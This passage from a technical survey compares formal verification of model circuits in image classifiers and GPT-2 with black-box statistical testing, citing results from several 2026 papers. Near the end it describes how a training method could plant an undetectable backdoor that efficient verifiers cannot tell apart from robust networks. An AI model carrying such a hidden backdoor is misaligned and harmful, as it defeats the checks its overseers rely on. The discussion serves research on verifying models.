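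Another approach looks for a circuit and proves that it matches the full model everywhere in a region, not just on sampled inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, connect the model and the circuit to the same input and use verification software to bound the difference between their outputs. They tested this on image classifiers:

| Dataset | Sampled circuits that stay within tolerance in the whole region | Time with sampling | Time with proof |
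|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All the circuits found with proofs stayed within tolerance, and they were only slightly larger than those found by sampling. The percentages for sampling may make the problem look worse than it is in practice, because a circuit fails if it exceeds the tolerance at even one point in a continuous region, although one such point is enough for an attacker.

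*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods to the language model GPT-2, certifying which token an attention head attends to most when the numerical representation of the input changes slightly. Earlier research had assigned the same role, spotting repeated names, to two heads in the 124-million-parameter version. On 60 prompts, one head kept its target every time under the smallest changes, while the method could certify the other only 1.7 percent of the time. Querying the model's output can't reveal this difference because it is in the model's internal mechanism.

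However, the largest changes used are at most about 7 percent of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one word. On the 355-million-parameter GPT-2, the method took about 45 minutes per input. It certified 41 percent of cases, although a search for counterexamples found none in 91 percent.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) consider replacing words with synonyms. For individual layers of GPT-2, they examine stand-ins whose features people can label, and bound how far each stand-in can depart from its layer. Retraining one stand-in lowered this bound by about 90 percent. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 strongest features that the feature would stay among the strongest after synonym changes. Their verifier can't yet handle the full model, so they check each layer separately.

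*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) also limits its claims to circuits. One such claim is that a circuit makes the same decisions as a symbolic program on a declared set of inputs. The paper explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

Faster software may not remove every barrier. Suppose a training method produces robust networks, whose answers don't change under small alterations to the input, but also allows an undetectable backdoor that makes every input vulnerable to such alterations. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that no efficient algorithm could tell the robust networks from the backdoored ones. An efficient verifier that never certifies a vulnerable network would therefore have to reject nearly all the robust ones too.

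### The case for testing from outside

Black-box certificates need far less access and computation than these proofs, whatever the model's size or architecture. If faults are accidental and do limited harm, a user may need only a bound on how often they occur.

These certificates also come with a stated error, which proofs from the weights don't always have. For anything deeper than GPT-2's first layer, Zhang and colleagues use a sampled estimate of one error term and, for whole-model checks, double it for safety. They don't say how likely the doubled estimate is to be too low. They searched for counterexamples near each of 50 inputs to GPT-2 and found none. If those inputs are a random sample, the bound for a clean pass gives 95 percent confidence that the same search would find a counterexample for at most 5.8 percent of inputs.
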